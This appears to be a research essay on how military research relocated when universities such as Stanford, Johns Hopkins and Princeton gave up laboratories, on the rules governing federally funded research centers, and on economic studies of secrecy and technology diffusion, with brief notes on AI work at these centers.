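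Dividing $800,000 by $2 million gives a relocated share of 0.4, but the two amounts may not be comparable. The $2 million covers all the electronics laboratories, while the $800,000 moved with the staff of one. One amount may also be annual and the other a total. It is unclear whether the $2 million includes overhead, but if it does, the share rises to 0.55. The rest of the money may have gone with the six founders or to other institutions. Some contracts may also have stayed at Stanford after their sponsors dropped the classification, and others may have ended. It is therefore better to treat 0.4 as the share that can be traced to SRI than as an estimate of all the work that continued.

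The move probably caused only a short delay, because the staff transferred within months of the senate's vote and took their tacit knowledge with them. The trustees did not settle the terms of SRI's sale until January, so SRI still belonged to Stanford that fall, and the campus ban had moved classified contracts from one part of Stanford's holdings to another.

Military research that was not classified stayed on campus. Students in a course that began that fall compiled a file of about 100 Defense Department contracts at Stanford. They found that professors emphasized the broad scientific questions in their projects, while the sponsors of the same projects emphasized military applications. Stanford's rules applied to secrecy, so a professor could still publish work that the Pentagon wanted for a weapon.

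### SRI after the separation

SRI kept growing after 1970, according to *A History of Stanford Research Institute*, an essay published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. SRI ran three military programs from the 1950s through the 1980s. One tested battlefield tactics for the Army at Fort Ord, California. Another assessed more than 250 systems for the Navy and contributed to Aegis, a weapon system for warships. The third studied military strategy. The essay mentions no interruption to them when SRI became independent of Stanford.

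According to Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank*, an article from the early 1970s, SRI had a staff of 2,600, had revenue of $70 million the previous year, and did highly classified research for the military. That revenue was about 20 percent higher than in 1969, although inflation accounts for much of the increase. Protests also continued. A flyer in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* called for a demonstration in January 1971 against an electronic warfare briefing at SRI.

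SRI opened an artificial intelligence center in the early 1960s, and the center left Stanford with the rest of SRI. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, was the largest single funder over the center's history. An early machine there, MINOS II, recognized patterns in images. Later projects dealt with language, problem solving, navigation and the analysis of visual scenes, and one program, PROSPECTOR, advised on where to look for mineral deposits. Much of this was general research, and DARPA funding alone does not make it weapons work. But divestment did not change the Pentagon's access to it. SRI Alumni's *AlumNews* (2026) mentions that SRI researcher Pat Lincoln is at DARPA.

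### JASON changes its address

SRI also took over running JASON, a group of scientists, mostly university professors, who advise the government on technical questions. During the Vietnam War, its members helped develop an electronic barrier meant to stop North Vietnamese troops from moving south. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in a database of archival records, lists three administrators. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, ran the group from 1959 to 1972, SRI ran it from 1973 to 1982, and MITRE took over in 1983.

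JASON's members could keep their university posts because they did the work together in the summer. The Defense Department remained their main sponsor. After DARPA canceled JASON's contract in 2002, the group was soon negotiating a new one with another Pentagon office, as Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports.

A campus ban does little to stop classified work, because professors can do it elsewhere. Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's engineering programs, wrote in 1966 that Harvard banned such work but generally tolerated it if its professors did it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he added. Marvin Goldberger was a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, and chaired Princeton's physics department in 1970, when Princeton was debating its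 own rules on classified research.

### Other universities

Johns Hopkins University gave up the Operations Research Office, an Army research center, in 1961, well before the campus protests. The Army wanted to remove the office's director, and the university refused to fire him. The two agreed to end the contract, and the Army set up the Research Analysis Corporation. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a study for Congress, reports that the staff, research program, equipment and leases all went to the new corporation. A few people resigned, but the work continued unimpaired. A military customer that wanted to keep a laboratory but change its parent organization could do so almost at once.

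Columbia University had two large military laboratories. Its Electronics Research Laboratories worked on radar. In 1967, a year before the student revolt at Columbia, they became the independent Riverside Research Institute, which continued doing defense work. Hudson Laboratories, which studied underwater sound for the Navy, closed in 1969.

Cornell University sold its Aeronautical Laboratory, which became a private company called Calspan in 1972 and continued to do military flight research. Selling a laboratory to a commercial owner goes further than the arrangements at MIT and Stanford, because it also removes the nonprofit status that might keep the laboratory from seeking more military business. Such a sale still doesn't reduce the military's demand for the research.

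The University of Michigan's Elderfield Committee chose to ban projects whose "specific purpose" was to kill or incapacitate people, and to allow other classified work. The university's Willow Run Laboratories specialized in radar and other surveillance sensors. A sensor that finds targets for someone else to attack could pass the committee's test, though finding targets is still a weapons use. In the early 1970s Willow Run left the university anyway and became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, which kept working on military sensors.

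Princeton had much less classified work to give up. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn led a committee there that found no explicit weapons research and almost no classified research. The Defense Department supplied about $3.6 million of the $15.5 million in research funding that the committee counted across 13 departments. The committee quietly dropped a proposal to refuse this money. It restated the policy against classified research. It also opposed keeping a classified library, but the faculty overruled it.

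One project that troubled the committee was the botanist William Jacobs's study of how leaves age and fall. The National Science Foundation had paid for such work before the Army did. Jacobs said none of it dealt with the practical problems of defoliation, but he used a compound, 2,4-D, that the military could use as a defoliant. Another professor learned that the research was restricted from release to foreigners. Jacobs told the committee he hoped that Princeton's defense contracts would end and that Congress would give the money to the National Science Foundation instead. The same research could then have continued openly, and the Army could still have read it.

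Princeton's other tie was to IDA, which rented a university building for a division that did mathematical research for the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. After years of protests, Princeton arranged to phase out the lease. IDA moved the division elsewhere in town and continued its work for the agency. Ending the lease displaced no contracts because the university had been only the landlord.

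In August 1970, opponents of the Vietnam War bombed the building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center at the University of Wisconsin, killing a researcher, injuring three other people and destroying part of the building. The bombing seriously disrupted the center, which mostly did basic mathematics and trained people in applied mathematics. The Defense Department removed the center from its list of federal research centers, but the Army continued to support it.

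In most of these cases, the share of classified work that moved elsewhere is hard to estimate. Bridger's survey of other campuses gives no staff or contract figures for Columbia, Cornell or Michigan, and a successor organization's survival doesn't show how much of the old work it kept.

| Work given up | Where it went | Staff moved | Later military work | Relocated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: SRI | Independent SRI | The whole organization | Army, Navy and strategy programs through the 1980s | Close to 1 |
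| Stanford: Systems Techniques Laboratory | SRI and new businesses | 25 to SRI; 6 started businesses | $800,000 in contracts at SRI | At least 0.4, if the figures share a base |
| Johns Hopkins: Operations Research Office | Research Analysis Corporation | Nearly all | Army operations research | Close to 1 |
| Columbia: Electronics Research Laboratories | Riverside Research Institute | No figure | Defense research | No estimate |
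| Columbia: Hudson Laboratories | Closed | No figure | No figure | No estimate |
| Cornell: Aeronautical Laboratory | Calspan | No figure | Flight research | No estimate |
| Michigan: Willow Run | Environmental Research Institute of Michigan | No figure | Radar and other sensors | No estimate |
| Princeton: IDA's lease | Another site in Princeton | IDA's own staff | Mathematics for the National Security Agency | Probably close to 1 |
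| Wisconsin: Army Mathematics Research Center | Stayed at Wisconsin | None | Mathematics for the Army | None displaced |

### Did any of the work end?

The clearest decline was at American University in Washington. In 1957 the Army established a center there, later named the Center for Research in Social Systems, to study guerrilla warfare. Professors turned against it in the late 1960s, and students protested. The Army reduced its support, and further budget cuts forced the center to shed much of its staff. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions no successor.

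The protests may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the Army was also cutting its support for other research centers, including the Research Analysis Corporation, which had left its university years earlier. After losing that support, the corporation sold itself to a private company, and the Army formed its own agency to do similar analysis. Some research on guerrilla warfare may have ended because the Army no longer wanted to pay for it, while the Army moved the analysis it still wanted inside the government.

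Hudson Laboratories may be another case in which research ended, because it closed instead of becoming independent. But other naval laboratories also studied underwater sound, and the Navy still needed to find submarines. Showing that some of Hudson's research ended would require tracing its projects and staff after 1969.

Individual scientists could end their own involvement. Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, had an Air Force grant for theoretical work on the structure of the atom. When he asked how the military justified paying for it, he was told that the work was vital to the Air Force's mission and that the reasons were secret. He gave up the grant, but his work was unclassified, so he could hardly have kept it from the Air Force.

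### Lesser-known universities and suburban firms

Bridger argues that protests moved some defense research from famous campuses to less prestigious universities and suburban companies. She writes that classified research that might have taken place at Princeton "now surely occurred elsewhere", most likely at a private defense firm. This is an inference, and Princeton is a weak example because it had so little classified research to displace.

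Bridger's evidence on universities is better. The Pentagon's Project THEMIS sought out departments that had done little defense research, and it gave $88 million to universities in 42 states over three years. The political scientist James Katz, whom she cites, thought the Pentagon was worried that Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley were turning away from military research. But THEMIS grew out of President Johnson's policy of spreading research money more widely, which he adopted in 1965, several years before Stanford and MIT changed their rules. The program might have gone ahead without the protests. Its spending also averaged about $29 million a year nationwide, less than twice what Stanford alone held in military contracts in 1969.

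Northeastern University in Boston openly sought the displaced work. In 1970 its president, Asa Knowles, told executives from companies such as Westinghouse and Dow Chemical that his students were "more business and industry oriented" and would spare them the "extremist attitudes" found elsewhere. Northeastern's research contracts grew dramatically during the 1970s. But Knowles had been building up the university since the 1960s, and some local technology firms worked with it because they found Harvard and MIT distant and wanted somewhere to train their employees. Bridger does not trace any contract from MIT or Harvard to Northeastern.

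The timing makes it less likely that the displaced research went to suburban firms. Many of the defense companies along Route 128, the highway around Boston, had spun off from university laboratories in the 1960s, before the campus bans. In 1970 and 1971, when they would have been taking in this research, they were laying off scientists and engineers because federal money for defense and space was shrinking. They recovered with the growth of computing and the military buildup of the 1980s, too late to explain where contracts went in 1969.

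According to Bridger's summary, Leslie names Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and Penn State among the new centers of military research in the 1980s. Penn State was not new to military research, since the Office of Technology Assessment lists a Navy ordnance laboratory there among the earlier federal research centers. Carnegie Mellon did gain a new Pentagon center, the Software Engineering Institute, but not until 1984, and it worked on software.

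Bridger is probably right that the protests made some sponsors and companies look beyond the elite universities, though she doesn't claim that the protests were the main cause of the changes in the defense industry. But the displaced contracts that can be traced most closely are those of Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory, and the largest known group of its staff took their contracts to SRI, an established military contractor nearby.

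## What are the walls around federally funded research centers built to stop?

The US government began separating research organizations from their parent organizations mainly so that no company could advise the Air Force on what to buy and then sell it the hardware. Several of today's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) began with those separations, and the rules for all of them still reflect concern about that conflict of interest. The government had been making these separations for two decades by the time MIT and Stanford gave up laboratories after people on campus objected to weapons research.

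### The bargain between a center and its sponsor

The rules for FFRDCs are in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing rulebook that the government is now rewriting. In a memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, the Pentagon told military contracting officers to use the new text from February 1, 2026. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the main terms of the old one, which appears in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*.

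Before creating a center, an agency must check that no existing government or private source could do the work as well. It must publish a notice at least 90 days in advance, define the center's mission and employ people who can judge the center's work. The Pentagon must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense money on a new center. In practice, it can't create one, because Congress has included a ban in every defense appropriations bill since 1993, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026).

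The agency and the center then sign a renewable sponsoring agreement of up to five years. It sets out the center's purpose, who owns the assets if the relationship ends, and whether the center may work for anyone else. Before each renewal, the agency reviews whether it still needs the center, whether another organization could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective. An agency that no longer needs a center can pass it to another agency or phase it out.

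The center gives up several ordinary business freedoms. It can't compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except to run a center. It can't manufacture in quantity unless a law allows it. It must avoid organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. Under a Pentagon rule, it also can't receive defense money if one of its board members sits on the board of a company with defense contracts, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy.

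The ban on commercial work is less strict than it sounds. The Office of Technology Assessment lists it among the basic terms that centers accepted, but the current regulation leaves the rules on outside work to each sponsoring agreement. Businesses funded $256.7 million of research at the centers in fiscal 2025, less than 1 percent of the total, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

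In exchange, the center's staff get access that an ordinary contractor doesn't have. They can see sensitive government data and competing suppliers' trade secrets, use government facilities, and work closely with government employees. The restrictions protect that access. If the center could bid for production contracts, it could use a rival's cost figures to compete against that rival. If it sold its own radar, it would have a reason to find fault with other suppliers' radars.

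None of these rules limits what the research is for. A center can design a nuclear warhead or study how to bomb an airfield, and the manufacturing ban usually means that someone else builds what it designs. Gallo quotes a Defense Department instruction that gives the department's research laboratories the job of prototyping new capabilities and transferring new technologies to the private sector.

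The walls do keep some knowledge inside the centers. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a center can write a system's specifications without revealing the classified information behind them. A radar manufacturer, for example, could learn what range its product needs without seeing the intelligence on enemy aircraft that determined the figure. This limits how many people know a secret, but it also helps manufacturers build weapons.

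The ban on competing also applies only to the center. The parent organization and its other subsidiaries can still bid, so MIT's campus departments can seek contracts that Lincoln Laboratory can't. The Pentagon makes an exception to the ban for three centers that work mainly as research laboratories (Lincoln, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a mathematics and computing center run by IDA), letting them respond to solicitations for research and technology programs.

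### RAND and Analytic Services

RAND, the model for these arrangements, began in March 1946, when the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract to study intercontinental warfare. The generals wanted to keep some of the scientists who had worked for them during the war, and they doubted that a university would accept such a secret project or that civil service pay would attract the right people.

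Other aircraft companies were suspicious of Douglas, a competitor that helped plan the Air Force's future. Douglas, in turn, believed the Air Force was denying it contracts in order to look fair. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) adds that the Air Force thought Douglas was neglecting the project and making too much money from it. The project moved to its own offices in 1947, but this didn't resolve the conflict. In 1948 it became the RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit with initial funding from the Ford Foundation.

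The Douglas employees who had done the work transferred to the new corporation, which had about 300 staff. Project RAND remained its main contract. Judging by the staff and the contract, nearly all of the work moved to the new corporation, and there is no sign of a gap. The separation ended Douglas's influence over the research, but the Air Force kept the same researchers.

The Air Force ran into the same problem a decade later. One of its planning offices relied on an engineering firm to judge whether proposed weapons were technically feasible. Melpar, which made test equipment for the military, bought the firm. In September 1957, Melpar won a contract to run a Scientific Analysis Office with the firm's staff. It tried to keep these analysts physically and organizationally separate from the rest of the company, but other companies and the Air Force's own research command still objected.

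The Office of Technology Assessment mentions no case of information leaking from the analysts to Melpar's sales staff. But competitors couldn't check that the partition worked, and their distrust was enough to end the arrangement. In July 1958, RAND helped set up a nonprofit called Analytic Services, or ANSER, around a core of the Melpar staff. Three years later, ANSER had 40 professionals and cut most of its ties to RAND, which kept two seats on its board.

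The Melpar case is relevant to a company that proposes to run military and civilian AI work in separate teams, because it suggests that an internal partition may work perfectly and still fail to convince outsiders. But the critics in 1957 were worried about unfair competition, and moving the analysts to a new employer fully resolved that worry. The move would not have addressed an objection to the weapons themselves.

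### Aerospace and MITRE

The Aerospace Corporation came out of a larger dispute. In 1954, the Air Force hired the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge to oversee the companies building its intercontinental ballistic missiles. The firm agreed not to bid on missile hardware. The division that did this work, the Space Technologies Laboratory (STL), saw both the government's plans and the contractors' private data. In 1958, Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a parts supplier that had made no such promise, to form TRW.

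A House subcommittee recommended in 1959 that STL become a nonprofit like RAND. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, wanted the Air Force to hire its own technical staff instead, arguing that coordinating the missile program was the government's job. Dale and Moy report that the House committee rejected this argument, and they see the decision as the first time Congress endorsed the role of such centers.

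TRW refused to give up STL, so the Air Force had to build a replacement, Aerospace. It opened in June 1960 with a contract and a $5 million advance. It had 15 staff after a month and more than 1,700 after six. Three quarters of its staff came from STL, and it bought its first buildings from STL. Aerospace gave STL a subcontract to continue the work during the changeover.

The 75 percent figure describes where Aerospace's staff came from, not how much of STL's work moved, so it is not a relocated share. TRW kept STL, and the Office of Technology Assessment does not count the staff who stayed there. Still, the figure shows how Aerospace could start so fast. Its engineers brought their tacit knowledge of the missile program with them, and the subcontract covered the work Aerospace had not yet taken over. The histories do not mention any missile delays caused by the change.

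MITRE's origin was closer to the university cases. SAGE, the air defense network it took over from Lincoln Laboratory, used radars and computers to direct the defense of North America. Lincoln had designed it, but MIT thought that putting it into operation was outside the laboratory's scientific mission. The Air Force lacked the staff to do it and did not want to give the work to a company that might profit from its own advice, so it set up MITRE as a nonprofit, using Lincoln's Computer Systems Division. The Office of Technology Assessment dates this to 1958, while Dale and Moy date it to 1956.

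In this case the boundary separated research from deployment, the same distinction that MIT's Pounds Panel drew in 1969. It limited what MIT did but not what the Air Force got, since MITRE finished the job and later worked on missile warning, airborne radar and the Strategic Defense Initiative. From 1959, MITRE also applied its radar and computing skills to civilian air traffic control, so the same organization carried knowledge from military to civilian use.

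The Arroyo Center, an Army policy research center, is an exception to this pattern. It began in the early 1980s at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. Caltech's faculty urged the university to give up the center, and in 1984 it moved to RAND. Only 13 employees went with it. RAND and the Army chose a new director and a new research agenda, because the Army did not think the old agenda met its needs.

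| New or relocated center | Previous home | Staff who moved | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1948 | Douglas Aircraft | The project's staff | Air Force studies of future warfare |
| Analytic Services, 1958 | Melpar | The core of the analysis office | Technical advice on Air Force plans |
| MITRE, 1958 | Lincoln Laboratory | The Computer Systems Division | Air defense engineering |
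| Aerospace, 1960 | Space Technologies Laboratory (TRW) | Three quarters of the new center's staff | Oversight of missile and space programs |
| Arroyo Center, 1984 | Jet Propulsion Laboratory (Caltech) | 13 | Army policy research, with a new agenda |

Caltech's withdrawal from Arroyo probably ended some research projects, but the Army did not try to save them and soon had a center that suited it better. In the other cases, the Air Force wanted the existing work to continue, and most or all of the necessary people moved.

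### How many centers there are, and who runs them

The Office of Technology Assessment's history gives inconsistent dates for the peak in the number of Defense Department centers. Its summary gives a peak of 43 in 1972, while its main text gives 1961 in one place and implies 1962 in another. The yearly counts in its Appendix B show that 1961 is correct, with 43 centers in that fiscal year, 37 in 1962 and only 13 in 1972. The summary may have the wrong year because the total for all agencies was 66 in both 1961 and 1972. However, 43 is only the highest recorded count, because no lists exist for 1959 and 1960.

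Universities ran 10 of the 16 Defense Department centers in June 1968 and 2 of the 10 in fiscal 1995. This looks like a retreat by universities from military research, and campus protests played a part. Demonstrations at the University of Rochester were one reason the Center for Naval Analyses left university management. The center's oldest unit began under MIT. The Franklin Institute, Rochester and the Hudson Institute then managed the center in turn, until it became independent in 1990. The Navy sponsored it throughout.

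But some university laboratories lost their FFRDC status and stayed at their universities. In the 1970s the Navy removed the FFRDC label from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins and the Applied Research Laboratory at Penn State, but continued to give both of them contracts. Both are now UARCs. More than 60 Defense Department centers have lost FFRDC status, and most continued in some other form. The drop in the number of FFRDCs is therefore a poor measure of how much military research ended.

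UARCs operate under looser rules than FFRDCs. According to Gallo, they must include education in their mission, but they have more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. The Pentagon must approve in advance all the work it places at its FFRDCs, while a UARC's main sponsor oversees only policy and contracts. In fiscal 2023, federal agencies committed between $355,000 and $963 million to each UARC.

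As of February 2026 there were 41 federally funded research and development centers, of which the Energy Department sponsored 16 and the Defense Department 10. Universities still run two of the Pentagon's ten, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. In fiscal 2024 these two spent $1.51 billion in federal research money, nearly all of it at Lincoln. That was 31 percent of the $4.83 billion spent at all ten.

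In fiscal 2025 the 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development, of which the Energy Department supplied $18.2 billion and the Defense Department $7.1 billion. The Defense Department also funds work at centers that other agencies sponsor. In fiscal 2024 it paid for $6.6 billion of work across all the centers, but its own ten spent only $4.83 billion from all federal sources, so at least $1.8 billion must have gone to other agencies' centers.

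The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the Energy Department. Together they spent $10.7 billion in federal research money in fiscal 2024, more than twice as much as all ten Defense Department centers. Not all of this was for weapons, but a count of military research that included only the Defense Department centers would leave out the country's nuclear weapons designers.

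### AI inside the centers

The federal centers develop their own AI and also bring in models from frontier companies. The Air Force and MIT set up their AI Accelerator in 2019, and the Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year on it. MIT faculty and students work there with Air Force personnel and staff from Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT kept when it spun off Draper. The teams have mostly trained their own specialized models.

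One project tackled navigation without GPS. An aircraft can estimate its position by comparing measurements of the Earth's magnetic field with a map, but its own electronics distort the measurements. The researchers trained a neural network to remove that distortion, and the Air Force tried the method on a C-17 transport plane in 2023. The team also released flight data for outsiders to work on the problem. Navigating a transport plane is not a weapons use, though the same method could help guide a missile. The Air Force gets a working method and trained personnel from the project, and the campus gets money, data and publishable research.

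The Software Engineering Institute has concentrated on testing and security. In 2023 it set up a team to respond to security flaws in AI systems, and in 2024 its researchers and OpenAI staff published joint advice on how to test language models for cybersecurity skills. In such work, the AI company supplies the model and learns about its weaknesses. The FFRDC rules serve their original purpose here, because a company can more safely show an unreleased model to a center that has no product of its own to sell.

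At the nuclear weapons laboratories, the commercial AI model itself crosses the boundary around the research center. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later said it was moving Venado to a classified network. Unlike the companies' direct contracts with the Pentagon, this arrangement gave access to scientists whose employers design nuclear weapons.

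OpenAI does not automatically receive the questions that scientists ask its model on a classified network, but people can still carry knowledge out. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would review proposed uses and advise on safety. Those researchers could bring back general lessons about where the model fails, but not the classified problems that exposed the failures. OpenAI's announcement listed nuclear security among the intended uses. That term can cover preventing the theft of nuclear material as well as maintaining warheads, so the announcement alone does not show that anyone used the model to design a weapon.

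The government has also shared nuclear expertise with an AI company to prevent weapons use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy or medicine. The agency had prepared the list so that it could share it with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations with Claude, and described the work in August 2025. If the boundary had stopped all nuclear knowledge from leaving the government, dangerous requests would have been harder for the company to recognize.

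### Independent advice and what it costs

Defenders of the centers say the centers can give a military sponsor advice it does not want to hear. RAND did so around 1960, when it did not support the Air Force's case for the B-70 bomber. The Air Force proposed cutting RAND's budget in half, to $7 million. RAND kept its independence that time because the Defense Department, which oversees the Air Force, restored the money before the budget reached Congress.

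Other episodes suggest that the centers can get too close to their sponsors. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, worried that RAND was becoming a captive of its client. In the late 1950s, IDA supplied much of the first working staff of ARPA (now DARPA), and they did the same jobs as the government employees beside them for higher pay. IDA also had staff on loan from industry, which created the kind of conflict of interest that the centers were meant to avoid.

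Critics have complained about the centers' pay from the start. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee called many nonprofit contracts "merely a subterfuge" for avoiding civil service salary limits. The committee was partly right. One reason the government created the centers was to hire people it could not attract at its own pay scales.

The need to protect data is a stronger argument for the centers than the claim that only they have the skills. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, argues that private firms can now do systems engineering as well as the centers can. Its members would gain if more of this work went to private firms, but the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, agreed in 2016 that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from a center. The board still saw good reasons to use the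 centers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and handling companies' confidential information. In 2019 government auditors found that all five of the Pentagon's study centers had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules.

The quality of the work is harder to judge. In 2022 the auditors found that the Pentagon office in charge of the centers did not receive yearly information on their performance. Without it, the department can't easily tell whether it is paying for independent judgment or just for a familiar contractor.

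The critics and defenders disagree about who should do the work. The contractors want private firms to do more of it, and the auditors in 1960 wanted the Air Force to do it itself, but neither change would have kept a capability from the military.

The restriction most likely to slow military research is Congress's annual limit on how much technical staff time the Pentagon can buy from its centers. Defense officials told auditors in 2018 that demand was well above this limit and that they had to postpone some work to later years. The military may avoid some of this delay by hiring someone else. Congress adopted the limit to control costs and keep the centers to their missions, and it applies equally to a study of missile targeting and a study of hospital staffing.

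## How much do secrecy and institutional walls slow the spread of technology?

In most of the separations described so far, the staff moved with the work, so those cases provide little evidence of how long a technology takes to cross an institutional wall when the people who understand it stay behind. Economists have found better evidence in episodes where a government blocked or opened the flow of information, money or contracts. Most of their studies follow technology from military to civilian use, or from one firm to another. A company that wants to keep its AI out of weapons is concerned with the spread from civilian to military use, and not all of the findings apply in that direction.

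### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep secret any invention that might help an enemy. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies the effects of these orders. Technical staff from four agencies reviewed applications that patent examiners had flagged, and one recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. The office then stopped examining the application, and an inventor who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

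The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. The orders covered 38 percent of radar patents applied for between 1939 and 1945. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

Gross matched archival lists of the secrecy orders to a file of nearly 2.5 million patents. He identified 8,475 secret applications, about three quarters of the total, and about 19,000 others that officials had reviewed and left open. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after 1945. He measured whether others built on an invention by counting the later patents that cited it.

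Officials chose the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would give the wrong answer. Secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than ordinary patents of the same class and year, when the average patent received 4.6. This difference would make secrecy seem to help ideas spread.

Gross instead compares long secrecy with short secrecy. Because most of the orders ended at about the same time, the length of an invention's secrecy depended mainly on when the inventor had applied. Secrecy added about 2.5 years to the wait for a patent on an application from 1940, 1.3 years on one from 1942, and almost nothing on one from 1945. He can therefore compare secret and open inventions within each year, and then see how the gap changed:

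Effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1945) − (secret − open, filed in 1940)

Each term is the chance that at least one later patent cited the invention. "Open" here means an application that officials reviewed but did not make secret, in the same technical class. Among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret applications from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive a citation than open ones. Secret applications from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely:

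6.4 − (−6.5) = 12.9 percentage points

Secrecy had little time to affect the classified inventions from 1945, so their lead reflects how much more important they were to begin with. If officials chose equally important inventions in 1940, those started with the same lead, but years of secrecy left them behind unclassified inventions.

Officials probably became less selective during the war, since the share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. That would make the estimate too low, whereas the comparison would fail if they had become more selective. Gross also checked whether secrecy affected how often firms cited their own patents. He found no effect, as expected, because a firm already knows about its own secret inventions.

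The result has weaknesses. It appears only when Gross excludes contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that ran much of the country's wartime research. Between 1940 and 1945, only 1943 differs clearly from 1940. The Patent Office didn't start printing citations until 1947, so the data omit any work before then that built on these inventions.

Secrecy mostly delayed the spread of technology to civilians. Inventions kept secret for less time received more citations from patents filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents or in books until 1945. Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogs contained almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents, but these terms were not significantly underrepresented in the 1949 catalog.

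The military could still get inventions that were kept secret from the public. In its letter to inventors, the Patent Office suggested that they offer their secret inventions to the government, and OSRD contractors could ask permission to share theirs with military suppliers. That may be why Gross found no effect of secrecy on contractors' inventions. A company that withholds a model from the public but licenses it to a military contractor should likewise expect to slow civilian use but not military use.

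Secrecy also drove some firms out of a field. A firm whose wartime patent applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a similar firm with almost no secret applications. Among firms without OSRD contracts, the difference was 40 points. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, though Gross thinks the larger effect on small firms suggests that research really did fall. The finding doesn't apply well to a company that refuses military work, because that company keeps its other customers, while a secrecy order could leave a firm with the government as its only customer.

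### What defense money does to private research

Institutional walls can also block funding. In *The intellectual spoils of war?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023) ask whether government research spending replaces private research or adds to it. They use data on industries in rich OECD countries and on firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make the spending look more productive than it is. To avoid this, they use predicted changes in defense research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects.

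One study finds that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. Private research also rises in the same industry in other countries. The method assumes that defense research spending affects private research only by changing how much research the government funds. But a military buildup usually brings weapons orders as well as research grants, and firms may do more research to win those orders. The estimate would then overstate the effect of the grants.

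This study measures spending, so it can't show how long a particular technology takes to reach a weapon. It is only indirectly relevant to separation. If a laboratory gives up defense contracts and a competitor takes them, the competitor's own research spending will probably grow too, which would strengthen a company willing to do military work.

Wartime money also had lasting effects on where research took place. Using data on all the inventions that OSRD funded, Gross and Sampat (2023) find in *America, Jump-Started* that its spending set off clusters of technology firms across the country, with effects on invention, new companies and jobs that lasted until at least the 1970s. An interview published by the American Economic Association cites Route 128 near Boston as an example. OSRD gave much of its money to places that already had strong laboratories, and some of these might have grown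 anyway, so the effect of its funding is harder to isolate.

The study again covers the flow from military to civilian use, so it does not estimate how fast an army can draw on civilian skills. It does suggest that a contract is much easier to move than a community of specialists. A new owner that hires the old staff and stays nearby, as Draper did, keeps the benefit of that community.

### What happened when the Air Force made it easier to sell

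*Opening up Military Innovation* comes closest to studying how technology moves from outside research into military use, the direction at issue here (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Political Economy, November 2025). It follows small companies that applied for Air Force research awards. In a conventional competition, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company can propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need.

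Three evaluators score each proposal separately, and the budget determines how many proposals win. A company just above the cutoff should therefore be much like one just below it, apart from the award. The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the program. The economists checked whether these companies later won defense contracts outside the program, through January 2023.

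Winning an open award raised a company's chance of such a contract by 11.4 percentage points, in a sample where about 17 percent of companies got one. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect, although it paid three times as much. The open competitions attracted younger companies, but this doesn't explain the result, because an open award raised the chance by 15.1 points among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one.

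Companies can move into military work very quickly. Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Anduril, a maker of military technology, got its first federal contract through an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023.

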